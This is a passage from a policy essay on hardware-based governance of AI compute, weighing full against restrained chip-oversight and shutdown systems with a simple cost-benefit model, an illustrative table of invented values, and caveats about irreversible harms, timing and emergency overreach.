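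Putting off the work is risky even if the longer forecast is right. Ansari estimates that chip production will stay concentrated enough for governments to impose new hardware until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. A programme that starts now might not finish until the end of 2034, so a two-year delay could make it miss even the optimistic date. It makes more sense to delay the power to stop chips, which carries the greatest risk of abuse, than to delay research on sensors and secure hardware that governments might never install.

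### Weighing protection against abuse

A simple model can compare a system that does more with one that is harder to misuse. A design is worth having if:

p × r × B > q × H + C

Here p is the chance that the world will need the system, B is the harm that a full system would avert, and r is the share of that protection the design keeps. On the other side, q is the chance that someone seriously abuses the system, H is the harm from that abuse, and C is the cost of building and running the system.

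Suppose p is 20 percent, B and H are both 100, and C is 1. A full system keeps all the protection (r = 1) but has a 10 percent chance of abuse. A restrained one keeps 60 percent of the protection and has a 2 percent chance of abuse. Their net benefits are equal:

full system: 0.20 × 1 × 100 − (0.10 × 100 + 1) = 9

restrained system: 0.20 × 0.6 × 100 − (0.02 × 100 + 1) = 9

All these values are invented, and changing one at a time shows which matter most.

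| Change | Full system | Restrained system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of need falls to 5% | −6 | 0 |
| Chance of need rises to 40% | 29 | 21 |
| Restrained system keeps only 30% of the protection | 9 | 3 |
| Abuse does twice as much harm | −1 | 7 |
| Multi-key approval halves the full system's chance of abuse | 14 | 9 |
| Restrained system's chance of abuse grows to 6% | 9 | 5 |

When B equals H and the costs are the same, the restrained system is better if p × (1 − r) is smaller than the difference between the two chances of abuse. With the starting values, both quantities equal 8 percent. Even if two people agree on every engineering question, the one who thinks AI will very likely prove dangerous should therefore prefer the full system, and the one who thinks this unlikely should prefer the restrained system or none.

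The calculation so far assumes that both systems are ready in time. Suppose instead that the restrained system has an 80 percent chance of being ready before the danger arrives and the full system only 30 percent, while the costs and chances of abuse stay the same. The restrained system then scores 6.6 and the full one −5. If the danger is forecast to arrive soon, the chance of being ready in time may matter more than any difference in what the finished systems could do.

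The value of r also depends on the danger. A restrained system might keep most of the protection against a company that wants to stay within the law, and very little against a government with a hidden cluster. An average of 60 percent could hide this difference. It would also leave out deterrence and false confidence. A developer who expects to be caught may never start, and a government that trusts a weak system may neglect other precautions.

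Multiplying chances by harms works poorly when either outcome could be permanent. Human extinction and an unremovable dictatorship are hard to put on one scale, and a small change in either number could reverse the answer. The model also adds up harms without accounting for who suffers them. The protection might benefit everyone, while the abuse might fall on a few companies, political opponents, or countries that import all their chips. The value of q can also change, because a limited system can expand and officials are most likely to overstep their powers in an emergency.

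Finally, the model gives having no system a score of zero. Barnett and colleagues argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures than targeted oversight beforehand. They favour a halt, which gives them a reason to make early controls look mild, but the point doesn't depend on their wider view. A frightened government without prepared tools might seize data centres or cut power to whole districts, with no limits on those powers agreed in advance.
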